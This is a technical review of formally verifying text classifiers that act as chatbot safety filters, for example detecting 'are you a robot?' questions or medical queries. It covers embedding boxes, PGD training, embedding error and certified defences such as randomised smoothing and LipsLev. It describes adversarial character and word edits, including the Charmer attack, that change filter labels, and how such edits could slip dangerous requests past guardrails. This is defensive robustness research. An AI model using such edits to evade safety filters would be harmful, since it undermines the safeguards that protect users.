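| PGD in character boxes | 51.70% | 76.58% | 77.59% | 77.98% | 95.09% |
| PGD in Polyjuice boxes | 57.45% | 82.24% | 81.94% | 83.48% | 93.49% |
| PGD in cubes, ε = 0.05 | 62.57% | 66.22% | 79.32% | 80.21% | 95.04% |

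PGD training raised verifiability for every type of region on both datasets, including four types of character box not shown in the tables. It lowered accuracy by about one point on the robot data. On the medical data, two of the three PGD classifiers were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

Casadio and colleagues write that data augmentation decreases verifiability, which fits their ERAN results better than their Marabou results. With ERAN, augmentation raised no result on either dataset. With Marabou, it lowered all 16 medical results by between 12 and 37 percentage points, but the robot results were mixed. Adding word edits lowered seven of eight robot results by less than two points each, while adding character edits raised seven of eight by two to six points.

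Overfitting may explain the medical losses, though the study does not test this. Adding character edits raised accuracy on the medical training data from 96.32% to 99.08%, while test accuracy fell by a percentage point. A classifier whose boundary bends closely around individual sentences can label all of them correctly and still change its label elsewhere in their boxes.

The PGD figures are also partly measured on training data. The classifier trained in word-edit boxes was checked on those same boxes, and the other regions surround the same original sentences. Each proof is still valid, but the percentages may overstate how many boxes around new sentences would pass.

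### Do the training boxes need edited sentences?

Casadio and colleagues' results with cubes weaken their conclusion that knowledge of the semantic boxes plays the key role in successful training. After training in cubes with ε = 0.05, which uses no edited sentences, Marabou verified 41.93% of the word-edit boxes, only three percentage points less than after training in those boxes. On the medical data, cube training gave higher verifiability than character-box training for all six types of character box, and did much worse only on the Polyjuice boxes. With ERAN, cube training gave the highest verifiability for every type of medical region, including the Polyjuice boxes.

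Semantic training does have an advantage in some cases. On the character boxes, training in character boxes beat cube training by 8 to 13 points for the robot data, and training in Polyjuice boxes beat it by 2 to 4 points for the medical data. Casadio and colleagues repeated their experiments five times but report no spread for verifiability, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from searching regions of a suitable size. On the medical data, cube training accounts for 15 of the 18 points that the best method gained on the mixed character boxes. On the robot data, it accounts for 17 of 26.

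Casadio and colleagues also trained classifiers in much larger regions, using the shrunken box around the whole positive class and the clustered boxes. ERAN still verified none of the shrunken boxes or the boxes from 50 clusters, and at most 6.00% of any clustered set. Training in the boxes from 200 clusters did raise test accuracy on both datasets by about one percentage point, to 94.45% for the robot questions and 95.43% for the medical queries.

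### The classifier that always answers "positive"

Verifiability has a loophole in these experiments: because the regions surround only positive sentences, a classifier that always answers "positive" would score 100%.

PGD training pushes the classifier toward labeling more inputs positive, because it searches boxes only around positive sentences. In the toy example, lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.30 raises the worst margin in the box from 0.04 to 0.09. It also flips the label to positive for any negative sentence with x₁ − x₂ between 0.30 and 0.35. Only the ordinary loss on the negative sentences counteracts this shift.

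Recall and precision reveal the shift. Recall is the share of positive sentences that the classifier labels positive, and precision is the share of sentences labelled positive that are actually positive. The always-positive classifier has 100% recall but only 50% precision when the classes are equally large, as they are in the robot test set.

Casadio and colleagues report both measures for a later experiment in which they trained classifiers in boxes built from up to 16 mixed edits per sentence. The table gives the robot results for the small encoder (S-BERT) and two larger ones (S-GPT). The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

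| Encoder and training | Recall | Precision | Negatives labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-BERT 22M, ordinary | 91.29% | 95.68% | 4% |
| S-BERT 22M, PGD | 98.63% | 84.97% | 17% |
| S-GPT 1.3B, ordinary | 87.25% | 96.20% | 3% |
| S-GPT 1.3B, PGD | 99.80% | 63.03% | 59% |
| S-GPT 2.7B, ordinary | 87.29% | 96.74% | 3% |
| S-GPT 2.7B, PGD | 99.80% | 60.18% | 66% |

A footnote in the study swaps the formulas for precision and recall, but the figures fit the usual definitions. Under those definitions, the figures for the ordinary S-BERT classifier give the reported accuracy of 93.57%.

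With S-GPT 2.7B, the largest encoder, PGD training raised the share of boxes that Marabou verified from 0.35% to only 11.63%. It also cut the number of missed questions from about 65 of 510 to one, but false alarms rose from about 15 of 510 to 337, and overall accuracy fell from 92% to 67%.

Casadio and colleagues argue that a safety filter can tolerate false alarms. That is plausible for the S-BERT classifier, but a chatbot that announces it is a machine after two out of three unrelated remarks would be hard to use. The rate may be lower in everyday conversation, because many of the test negatives were designed to resemble the positives. Casadio and colleagues advise against using the trained S-GPT 2.7B classifier for verification. They recommend ordinary classifiers with a precision above 95%, including the ordinary S-GPT 2.7B classifier, for which Marabou could verify almost no boxes.

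The downside was much smaller on the medical data. With S-BERT, training raised recall from 93.25% to 97.36% and lowered precision from 95.23% to 93.35%, or about four fewer misses and two more false alarms for every 100 medical queries. Verifiability rose from 58.71% to 70.61%, so a simple shift towards "positive" would not explain the classifier's improvement well.

The study does not report precision for the classifiers in the two earlier tables, but their accuracy limits how far they can have shifted towards answering "positive". The robot classifier trained in word-edit boxes reached 92.37% accuracy on equally large classes, so it mislabelled at most about 15% of the negative sentences. The rise in its share of verified boxes from 11.69% to 45.12% therefore did not come from answering "positive" to everything, though a smaller shift may have contributed.

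To separate the two effects, a researcher could add a constant to the ordinary classifier's positive score until it produced as many false alarms as the trained one, then verify the same regions for both. Any remaining advantage of the trained classifier would come from a better-shaped boundary. If regions were also drawn around negative sentences, a classifier could no longer pass every region by always predicting positive, because it would fail on all the negative ones.

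### Newer certified training methods

Recent work on certified training for text deals mainly with attacks that replace words with synonyms. *S-GBT* (2026) trains models so that their gradients vary less as the input changes. A classifier with a nearly constant gradient behaves almost like a linear one, and the smallest margin of a linear classifier is easy to calculate. *S-GBT* reports significantly better certified robustness on several benchmark datasets. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) considers guarantees against a limited number of single-character edits.

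These methods also depend on assumptions about the attacker. According to *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, most certified defences unrealistically assume that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. Training in semantic boxes similarly depends on the edits the developer chose.

It remains unclear whether the loss of accuracy has shrunk for classifiers like those in the 2025 study. Certified robustness to word substitutions is a different property from stability in a box around a sentence embedding, so progress on the first does not show that the second now involves a smaller loss of accuracy. A direct comparison would need to apply the newer methods to the same boxes and report both precision and verifiability.

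## Which sentences lie inside a verified region?

Training can make more boxes pass, but the boxes contain vectors, and a chatbot's users type sentences. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for two mismatches between regions and sentences. Most vectors in a region match no sentence, and the region may also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning.

### Vectors without sentences

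A box contains infinitely many vectors, and even the ones a computer can store far outnumber the sentences of limited length. In the common 32-bit format, there are about 3.4 million numbers between 0.25 and 0.35, so a 30-dimensional cube with these bounds in every dimension contains about 10¹⁹⁶ storable vectors. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10¹⁴⁸ strings of up to 100 characters, most of them gibberish. Even if every one of these strings landed in the cube, at most about one storable vector in 10⁴⁸ would match a string.

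These extra vectors make a region harder to verify, because the check can fail on a vector that no user could produce, but they do not weaken a proof that succeeds.

The encoder also has no inverse, so a researcher cannot list the sentences in a region and can only check whether a given sentence falls inside it. Any claim about what a region contains therefore depends on which sentences the researcher tested.

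### A question about something else

One of the positive sentences in the robot data is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" When Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase it, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks what the chatbot is. If the new sentence's embedding lies in a region verified as positive, the proof correctly guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it as a question about the chatbot's identity.

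Such errors can arise when the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together, or when an edit meant to preserve the meaning changes it. Casadio and colleagues present the conversation question as an example of an encoder error, but the edit could also be the cause. If a researcher uses this rephrasing to build the box, the box contains the rephrasing's embedding by definition, even if the encoder places it far from the original.

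### Measuring embedding error

Suppose the regions S₁, …, Sₗ should contain only sentences of class c, and let V be a set of embeddings of sentences from other classes. Casadio and colleagues define

embedding error = [1(V ∩ S₁ ≠ ∅) + … + 1(V ∩ Sₗ ≠ ∅)] / l,

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. They also report false positives, the share of V that lies in at least one region. If four regions face ten negative sentences and three of these lie in the same region, the embedding error is 25% and the false positive rate is 30%.

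They measured both on the boxes built from up to 16 mixed edits per positive sentence. For V, they edited the negative sentences the same way, which gave 40,270 embeddings for the robot data and 12,709 for the medical data. "Filtered" boxes leave out edits whose embeddings point in a very different direction from the original sentence's. The table compares trained classifiers with and without filtering only for S-BERT.

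| Encoder and training | Robot: boxes verified | Robot: boxes with an error (of 3,400) | Robot: negative edits inside | Medical: boxes verified | Medical: boxes with an error (of 989) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-BERT, ordinary, filtered | 2.56% | 1 (0.03%) | 27 | 58.71% | 0 |
| S-BERT, PGD, unfiltered | 15.92% | 1 (0.03%) | 72 | 70.61% | 0 |
| S-BERT, PGD, filtered | 21.89% | 3 (0.09%) | 101 | 73.47% | 0 |
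| S-GPT 1.3B, ordinary | 0.34% | 0 | 0 | 11.02% | 0 |
| S-GPT 1.3B, PGD | 11.27% | 2 (0.06%) | 27 | 20.19% | 0 |
| S-GPT 2.7B, ordinary | 0.35% | 0 | 0 | 13.44% | 0 |
| S-GPT 2.7B, PGD | 11.63% | 1 (0.03%) | 18 | 24.92% | 0 |

Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem exists but is less severe than one might fear, and that a developer could in theory remove the few affected regions. The medical result is more convincing. None of the 12,709 edits, which come from about 1,050 negative sentences, fell inside a verified box. If each sentence counts as one independent trial, this suggests with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of similar sentences would fall inside one. The robot negatives are a harder test because they were designed to resemble the positives.

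The robot percentages understate how often a verified box contains an error. The count of boxes with an error seems to include only boxes that passed verification, because it differs between the ordinary and PGD-trained S-BERT classifiers, which were tested on the same filtered boxes. The percentages, however, divide by all 3,400 boxes. Among the boxes that passed, the share with an error is between about 0.2% and 1% for the five classifiers that have any. A single box can also contain many wrong sentences. The one affected box in the unfiltered S-BERT test holds 72 negative edits, which must come from at least five different sentences.

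Verification keeps the number of boxes with an error low, because a box containing negative sentences can pass only if the classifier mislabels all of them. PGD training makes the classifier predict "positive" more often, and with it the number of filtered S-BERT boxes with an error rose from one to three. Embedding error measured this way therefore depends on the classifier as well as the encoder, and it does not show how often the encoder puts negative sentences into boxes that failed verification.

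The verified boxes contain few of the classifier's false positives for the same reason. With S-GPT 2.7B, the trained classifier labelled about two thirds of the negative test sentences positive, but only 0.04% of the negative edits lay in verified boxes.

The choice of sentences is a more serious limitation. V contains only edits of negative sentences, and the study treats every edit of a positive sentence as positive. The question about enjoying conversation is an edit of a positive sentence, so if it lay in a verified box, it would raise generalisability without counting as an embedding error. A bad edit affects the metric only indirectly, when it enlarges a box enough to include an edited negative sentence.

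Some of the errors that Casadio and colleagues found are debatable. One sentence inside a verified box is "You a chump", an edit of "Are you a chump?" The dataset labels "are robot you you a" negative because it is ungrammatical, but the study's word-order edits can turn a positive question into a very similar string and keep the positive label.

### Do edited sentences keep their label?

To find out how often edits change the label, Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to compare 290 pairs of original and edited sentences, 160 from the robot data and 130 from the medical data. Rules that change characters or words produced 190 of the edits, and Vicuna produced the other 100. The annotators rated each pair for similarity of meaning, grammar and label consistency, or whether the edited sentence should still get the original's label.

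One annotator judged the label unchanged for about 88% of the edits and the other for about 85%. The figures ranged from 85% to 98% for the rule-based edits and from 70% to 88% for Vicuna's rephrasings.

The annotators often disagreed about which edits had changed the label. Casadio and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 if the raters' judgements are unrelated. The ICC was 0.29 for label consistency (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.39) and 0.43 for grammar, both of which they describe as below satisfactory. Agreement on meaning was moderate.

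The percentages can be high while agreement is low because the annotators agree mostly on easy cases. If the ratings were yes or no and the ICC behaved like an ordinary correlation, both annotators would have rejected about 15 pairs. One would have rejected about 20 more alone, and the other almost 30 more. At least one annotator would then have doubted the label of about 22% of the edits.

Both annotators judged that one edit kept the original sentence's meaning but changed its label. The original asks whether a computer's ability to feel emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", and the edit replaces "you" with "it". The study also lists this edit among the negative sentences found in verified boxes. The dataset labels the original negative, so a changed label would make the edit positive, and its presence in a verified box would no longer be an embedding error. On a plain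 reading, though, the original is closer to a question about the chatbot than the edit is, so different people may label such a sentence differently.

Even a small rate of bad edits matters, because a box must contain every edit used to build it. If each of n edits changes the label with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the box contains at least one such edit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

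A box in the last experiment uses up to 11 rule-based edits and 5 rephrasings. At the lowest label-change rates from the human check (2% for rule-based edits and 12% for rephrasings), 58% of such boxes would contain at least one edit with a changed label. At the highest rates (15% and 30%), 97% would. The true share is probably lower, since edits of the same sentence tend to fail together, and the annotators' sample also included edits of negative sentences. But it could be hundreds of times higher than the reported embedding error of at most 0.09%, which does not count these sentences.

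A two-dimensional example shows how one bad edit can make a box fail. Suppose the vectors for a robot question and its good edits lie between 0.28 and 0.33 horizontally and between −0.22 and −0.18 vertically. The toy classifier labels a vector positive if x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.35. The smallest difference in this box is 0.46, so the box passes. Now suppose a rephrasing no longer asks the question, and its vector is (0.10, 0.05). Expanding the box to include it makes the area 31 times larger. The difference at the new point is only 0.05, so the classifier labels it negative and the box fails.

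In this example the classifier is right, and the proof should fail. Part of the low verifiability on the robot data may have the same cause. PGD training can turn such a failure into a certified mistake, because it treats every vector in the box as positive and so trains the classifier to mislabel the bad edit.

The medical boxes are less vulnerable because their class is broad. Vicuna rephrased "How long will I be contagious?" as "How many years will I be contagious?" and "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" Both results are odd but still concern health. Casadio and colleagues point out that invented content would be a bigger problem if the labels also recorded how serious a query is. An added symptom can make a trivial query urgent, even though the query is still medical.

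### Filtering by cosine similarity

Checking tens of thousands of edits by hand is expensive, so Casadio and colleagues also tried an automatic filter. It compares the embeddings u and v of the original and the edited sentence by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The filter keeps an edit if this value is above 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 53 degrees. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 4) give exactly 0.6, and their lengths don't affect it.

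With S-BERT, the filter kept 67% of Vicuna's rephrasings of the positive robot questions, 88% of the character edits and 99% of the word edits. For the medical queries, it kept at least 92% of each kind. The order for the robot questions is suspicious if the filter is meant to detect changes of meaning, because the word edits include negating a verb and deleting a random word, which can change a question's meaning, while a missing letter rarely does.

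The filter relies on circular reasoning. The researcher wants to know whether the encoder places sentences with similar meanings close together, but the filter uses that closeness to decide which sentences have similar meanings. An edit that changes the meaning passes the filter if the encoder places it close to the original, although this is the kind of error that matters. The filter also drops a good paraphrase if the encoder places it far away, and the smaller box may no longer contain it. The number of sentences that pass also depends on the encoder. S-GPT 2.7B kept 82% of the robot rephrasings, 15 percentage points more than S-BERT. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that the filter relies on the encoder and that its results look much more optimistic than the human ratings.

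Filtering raised verifiability from 15.92% to 21.89% on the robot data and from 70.61% to 73.47% on the medical data. This is weak evidence that the filter removes the right edits, because smaller boxes are easier to verify no matter which edits it removes. Embedding error is a better test, and on the robot data it rose from one box to three. With counts this small, the increase may be due to chance, but the result doesn't suggest that the filter makes the regions cleaner.

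Casadio and colleagues were surprised that generalisability also rose, from 19.00% to 21.65% on the robot data, even though the boxes had become smaller. The increase makes sense if these figures count only edits in verified boxes, because more boxes pass verification, although each contains fewer edits.

Two published filtering results are hard to explain. With all three encoders, the filter kept 99% of the word edits of positive robot questions but less than 13% of the word edits of negative ones. The program may have compared the negative edits with the wrong originals. That would not affect embedding error, which is calculated without them. But if the edits themselves were garbled, 43% of the negative test sentences would be poor imitations of what users type.

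The other problem concerns the study's figures for word overlap. On average, 23% of the words in a medical query reappeared in its rephrasings before filtering and 55% afterwards. But the filter kept 92% of the rephrasings. If those averaged 55%, the whole set would average at least about 51%, even if the removed rephrasings shared no words with their originals. The two figures therefore cannot both be averages over the same set of rephrasings, so they provide no independent check on the filter.

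### What generalisability leaves out

Generalisability also counts edits in regions that failed verification, so certified coverage can be much lower. The word-edit boxes contain 47.67% of the edited robot questions, and Marabou verified 45.12% of these boxes after training. If passing and failing boxes held the same number of edits on average and none overlapped, certified coverage would be 47.67% × 45.12% ≈ 21.5%. The study does not report the true figure, which could be close to zero or close to 47.67%. Larger boxes contain more edits but pass less often, which would lower the figure, while overlap would raise it because an edit needs to be in only one verified box.

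Generalisability also counts test edits that repeat sentences used to build the boxes. Suppose the box for "are you a robot?" uses one edit of each of the six types of word edit, and the test applies each type four times. Changing the verb's tense, negating it and switching between singular and plural each have only one possible result, so all 12 of these test edits repeat sentences that built the box. Deleting a word and repeating a word each have four possible results, and swapping neighbouring words has three, so these types add about three repeats on average. About 15 of the 24 word edits in the test would therefore lie in the box by construction. Longer questions would have fewer repeats.

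The mixed-edit experiment counts only edits in verified boxes, and its test edits appear to be the same ones used to build the boxes. The filtered medical results support this reading. The filter kept 96.2% of the medical edits, and 73.47% of the boxes passed verification. If each kept edit lies in its own box and hardly any lie in another, the verified boxes should contain 96.2% × 73.47% ≈ 70.7% of all edits, which is close to the reported 70.60%.

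Even a perfect count would measure only how well the boxes cover the edits made by one program. A more informative test would use questions that people wrote without seeing the originals. Annotators would label these questions, and the test would report the share of correctly labelled positives that fall inside verified boxes and the number of negatives that do. The robot dataset's 510 positive and ambiguous test sentences could be a starting point, although the grammar that generated many of them also generated the training sentences.

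### False alarms and missed dangers

The consequences of an embedding error depend on the region's label. Suppose a filter blocks dangerous requests before they reach a chatbot. If a harmless question falls inside a region verified as "dangerous", the filter is certain to block it and annoy the user. If a dangerous request falls inside a region verified as "safe", the filter is certain to let it through, and the operator has a proof that seems to justify this.

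For example, a developer might draw a region around "which wine goes well with fish?" and verify it as non-medical. If the encoder placed a question about taking painkillers with wine in the same region, the classifier would be guaranteed to treat it as an ordinary question. If the region were instead drawn around the painkiller question and verified as medical, and the wine question fell inside it, the chatbot would only refuse to recommend a wine.

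This is why Casadio and colleagues verify regions only for the class that the filter must catch. The only possible error inside such a region is a false alarm. Kezins and Ekka (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, make the same choice for guardrail classifiers, which screen users' prompts to a language model. They enclose a classifier's internal representations of known harmful prompts in a convex region and calculate the region's worst point directly, so the proof takes time proportional to the number of dimensions. A harmless prompt may still lie inside the region, and a certificate would then guarantee that the classifier flags it.

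Regions around negative sentences would expose a classifier that always answers "positive", but their embedding errors would be more dangerous than those of regions around positive sentences. The edits would also need more care, because deleting one word from the harmless question "are you a robot fan?" leaves "are you a robot?". If a box built from that edit were verified as negative, the chatbot would be guaranteed not to disclose what it is when asked that question.

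False alarms also matter, especially if positive sentences are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 asks whether the chatbot is human, and a filter reacts only to sentences in verified boxes. The filtered S-BERT boxes contain 21.65% of the positive edits and 0.25% of the negative ones. If real messages fell inside the boxes at the same rates, 100,000 messages would produce about 22 correct detections and 250 false alarms. Everyday messages would probably produce far fewer false alarms than the dataset's negatives, which are deliberately difficult.

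Casadio and colleagues suggest combining the verified regions with the classifier, so that the filter can also catch questions outside the regions. The combined filter gives the same answers as the classifier alone, because the classifier already labels everything in a verified region positive. The regions only add a guarantee for some of those answers.

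## Does a certificate stop someone who edits the text?

Suppose a researcher has certified a cube around the embedding of "are you a robot?", and a user who wants to fool the chatbot changes this question, s, into an edited version, s′. The developer would like to reason as follows:

1. The edit is small, so E(s′) lies in the certified cube.
2. The classifier labels every vector in the cube "positive".
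3. The classifier therefore labels s′ "positive".

The certificate proves step 2, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is a claim about the encoder, which the verifier does not check. That claim needs its own proof because an edit that looks small to a reader may move the embedding a long way.

### What a bound on the encoder would have to show

Let A(s) be the set of edits the developer wants to withstand, such as all versions of s with at most two wrong letters. Step 1 then requires a proof that

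|E(s′)ⱼ − E(s)ⱼ| ≤ ε for every s′ in A(s) and every coordinate j.

If the developer reduces the embeddings to 30 numbers, the bound only has to hold for those 30. One way to get the bound is to find a constant K such that no single edit to any text changes a coordinate by more than K. Then r edits change a coordinate by at most rK, and the cube covers all r edits if rK ≤ ε. With K = 0.02, a cube with ε = 0.05 would cover two edits, and a cube with ε = 0.005 would cover none. K must bound the largest change rather than the average, because an attacker can choose the edit that moves the embedding furthest.

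There is little reason to expect a small K for the encoders in the 2025 study. Before a transformer processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into common words and word fragments. It might keep "robot" whole but split "robt" into "rob" and "t", so one missing letter changes both the number of tokens and the tokens themselves. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* lists tokenizers among the main obstacles to certifying modern text classifiers. Another is that no finite constant limits how fast a standard transformer's output can change with its input vectors. Some K must exist for texts of limited length, because there are only finitely many such texts, but it could be far larger than the half-width of any cube that passes. Casadio and colleagues do not compute K.

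For a short list of edits, the developer can check step 1 by running the encoder on each edited string. With an alphabet of 40 characters, about 1,300 strings differ from the 16-character "are you a robot?" by one inserted, deleted or replaced character. Roughly 850,000 differ by two such edits, and hundreds of millions by three. The first set is easy to encode, but the developer could then classify each embedding too, which would prove step 3 for the whole set without a cube. A certificate saves work only if a bound on the encoder replaces the list of edits.

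### The same classifier on edited questions

In the 2025 study, step 1 almost never held for the small robot cubes (ε = 0.005). ERAN certified 88.67% of these cubes, but at most 1.95% of the edited questions landed in the cube around the original question.

The classifier's mistakes on edited text are consistent with this. For a network built the same way, recall fell from 91.29% on the test questions to 71.86% on versions edited by rule or rephrased by Vicuna. If the edits are spread evenly over the questions, at least a fifth of the edits to correctly recognised questions changed the network's prediction.

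If cubes around test sentences passed as often as the others, and every edit had stayed in its cube, the certificates alone would have guaranteed a recall of at least 88.67%. Under the same assumption about pass rates, at least 17% of the edits must have left their cubes.

The comparison is inexact because the cubes surround sentences from outside the test set, while the recall figures come from test sentences. No single sentence is known to have both a certified cube and a misclassified edit. Some of the drop may also come from edits that changed a sentence's true label, which the classifier was right to classify differently. In the human check, annotators judged that 12% to 15% of edits had changed the label. If the same share applied here and the classifier got all of those edits right, they would account for more than half of the drop.

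After PGD training in boxes built from mixed edits, the robot classifier recognised 94.66% of the edited questions, although Marabou verified only 15.92% of those boxes. Many of the ordinary classifier's regions were certified, yet it recognised fewer edited questions. Much of this contrast comes from the difference in region size, and the trained classifier also raised more false alarms. Even so, the share of certified regions is by itself a poor measure of how a classifier handles edited text.

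These recall figures come from random edits, but an attacker can keep trying. If each edit succeeded 28% of the time, independently of the others, five attempts would have an 81% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, because edits of the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

### Certificates that start from the words

Other certificates avoid the missing step by starting from the text. They fix a set of permitted edits and prove that the whole system gives the same label to every text those edits can produce. Casadio and colleagues trace this work back to 2019, when Robin Jia and colleagues certified small text classifiers against word substitutions.

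Their method gives each word a short list of permitted substitutes. The program looks up each substitute's vector in a fixed table, finds the smallest box containing these vectors, and uses interval bound propagation to bound the network's output over the boxes. Suppose each word had a single number instead of a vector, and the classifier labelled a sentence positive if the numbers added up to more than 0.5. In "am i talking to a robot", "talking" (0.2) may become "speaking" (0.1) or "chatting" (0.3), and "robot" (0.9) may become "bot" (0.8) or "machine" (0.6). If the other words count as 0, the lowest possible total is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so one calculation certifies all nine sentences. With ten replaceable words and three choices for each, one calculation would cover 59,049 sentences.

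The boxes contain every permitted sentence because the word vectors come straight from the table. The method doesn't cover substitutes missing from the lists, or added or deleted words.

Spelling errors are harder to enclose in this way. If any letter can replace any other at any position, the box contains every text of the same length, and no useful classifier can pass. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, also in 2019, therefore allowed only replacements by neighbouring keys on an English keyboard. They ran each edited text through the first layers of the network and drew the box around the results. With one wrong letter, a news text had at most 722 versions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* allows any inserted, deleted or replaced character, which raises the maximum to 85,686. In its tests, the interval method took longer than classifying every edited text and gave a weaker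 answer.

Shi and colleagues (2020) and the DeepT verifier (2021) extended deterministic proofs to transformers with around a million parameters. Both methods bound the whole network's output over a ball around a sentence's word vectors. A user can easily check whether the ball includes a given synonym, because the distance between two word vectors is the same in every sentence. This is much simpler than bounding how far a sentence embedding moves. The proofs don't cover inserting or deleting a word, because that changes the number of vectors.

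### Voting on damaged copies

Randomised smoothing takes a vote among the model's predictions on many randomly changed copies of a text. It can handle much larger models because it treats the model as a black box. SAFER (2020) applied it to transformers with around 100 million parameters, using random synonym substitutions. CluCERT (2025) defines its certificate by the number of changed tokens and does not cover insertions or deletions.

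Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the copies by randomly deleting tokens. Suppose each token disappears with probability p, and a share q of the copies gets the label "positive". An attacker now replaces one token. In the copies where this token disappears, which make up a share p of the total, the original and the edited text look the same. Only the remaining copies, a share of 1 − p, can change their votes, so the share of positive votes is still at least

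q − (1 − p).

For r replaced tokens, the limit is q − (1 − pʳ). With two classes, the certificate holds if this limit exceeds one half. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.95, five replacements leave at least 54% of the votes positive. Six could bring the share down to 48%.

The same reasoning gives a limit of pʳq for r inserted tokens and (q − 1 + pʳ)/pʳ for r deleted ones. In this example, the certificate covers up to six insertions or 21 deletions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also identifies substitutions as the worst case for this type of certificate.

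The smoothing only deletes tokens, but its certificate also covers insertions and replacements, because two similar texts often become identical once the tokens that differ are deleted. In practice, q isn't known exactly, so Huang and colleagues estimate it from 4,000 copies and use a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. In their experiments, labelling one text takes 1,000 copies. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the underlying model alone has no guarantee.

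Longer texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and still be recognisable. Huang and colleagues therefore let the deletion rate rise with the number of tokens n:

p = max(p₀, 1 − k/n).

With p₀ = 0.9 and k = 20, a text of 200 tokens loses 90% of them and a text of 2,000 tokens loses 99%, so about 20 remain in both cases. Varying the rate complicates the proof, because an insertion changes the deletion rate as well as the text. The program raises r step by step from 0, checking every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to r.

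They tested the method with the language model RoBERTa on spam, reviews and unreliable news. Compared with earlier methods, it increased the average certified number of edits by more than 50% and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most two percentage points. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is only about four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by several million.

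Not all smoothing certificates avoid the problem with step 1. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* says that Text-CRS (2024) certifies against word substitutions, insertions, deletions and reorderings. Huang and colleagues object that its guarantees for permutations and small changes apply to the embedding space and typically fail to cover even a single edit as they define it. If they are right, Text-CRS has the same gap between vectors and text as the hypercube check.

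### A limit on every character edit

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, calls this distance a principled foundation for extending network sensitivity bounds to language. LipsLev, the method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, computes such a bound for convolutional networks, which combine the vectors of neighbouring characters.

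The first step is to bound how far one edit can move the input. An insertion or deletion adds or removes one character vector, so its effect is at most the length of the longest vector. A replacement swaps one vector for another, so its effect is at most the largest distance between two character vectors. Let M be the larger of these two limits. Each later layer can multiply the change by at most a known factor, and the product of M and all these factors is a constant G. One edit can lower the margin by no more than G, so the label is safe for at least

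⌊g(s)/G⌋ edits,

where g(s) is the margin and the brackets mean rounding down. If M = 1.1 and the later layers multiply a change by at most 2 and 0.5, then G = 1.1. A text with a margin of 2.5 is safe against two edits, since 2.5/1.1 ≈ 2.3.

This is the kind of bound the hypercube argument lacks, and it is deterministic. Computing it takes one run of the network, whereas trying every edit takes one run per edit. But it applies only to convolutional networks that read individual characters, and the experiments use a single convolutional layer.

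The paper also reports attacks on its certified models using Charmer, a program that searches for harmful character edits. The table shows the percentage of texts that the classifier labelled correctly before and after the attack, and the percentage with a certificate. The results for each dataset are for the model version with the highest certified accuracy for one edit.

| Dataset | No edits | One edit: after attack | One edit: certified | Two edits: after attack | Two edits: certified |
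|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.20% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 69.69% | 45.26% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

Even on models trained for certification, the Charmer attack changed the label of 38% of the correctly classified news texts and 63% of the short reviews with two character edits. This does not contradict the certificates, because the attack can only have succeeded on texts without one. For one edit, classifying every possible edited text gave an accuracy within 0.17 percentage points of the accuracy under Charmer in every test, so Charmer misses very few successful single edits. The exhaustive check also means that about 23% of the news texts withstand every possible one-character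 edit even though LipsLev cannot prove it.

Training for certificates greatly reduces accuracy. In a separate test on SST-2, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy and no certified texts, while LipsLev training gave 63% to 67% accuracy and certified 7% to 11% of the texts. Another model reached 55.7% certified accuracy because it gave almost every text the same label, much like the classifier that always outputs "positive".

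Huang and colleagues report that LipsLev's accuracy and guarantees are much weaker than those of randomised smoothing. Neither group tested its method on the robot questions, so there is no direct comparison with the hypercubes.

| Certificate | Edits it covers | Part of the system | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around a sentence embedding | Only those whose embeddings land in the box | Classifier after the encoder | Deterministic |
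| Interval bounds (2019) | Listed word substitutes or neighbouring keys | Whole network, around 100,000 parameters | Deterministic |
| Balls around word vectors (2020–2021) | Substitutes whose vectors lie in the ball | Transformer after the word table, around 1 million parameters | Deterministic |
| SAFER | Listed synonyms | Smoothed classifier, around 100 million parameters | Probabilistic |
| AdaptDel | Inserted, deleted and replaced tokens | Smoothed RoBERTa classifier | Probabilistic |
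| LipsLev | Inserted, deleted and replaced characters | Whole convolutional network | Deterministic |

### Small edits that change the meaning

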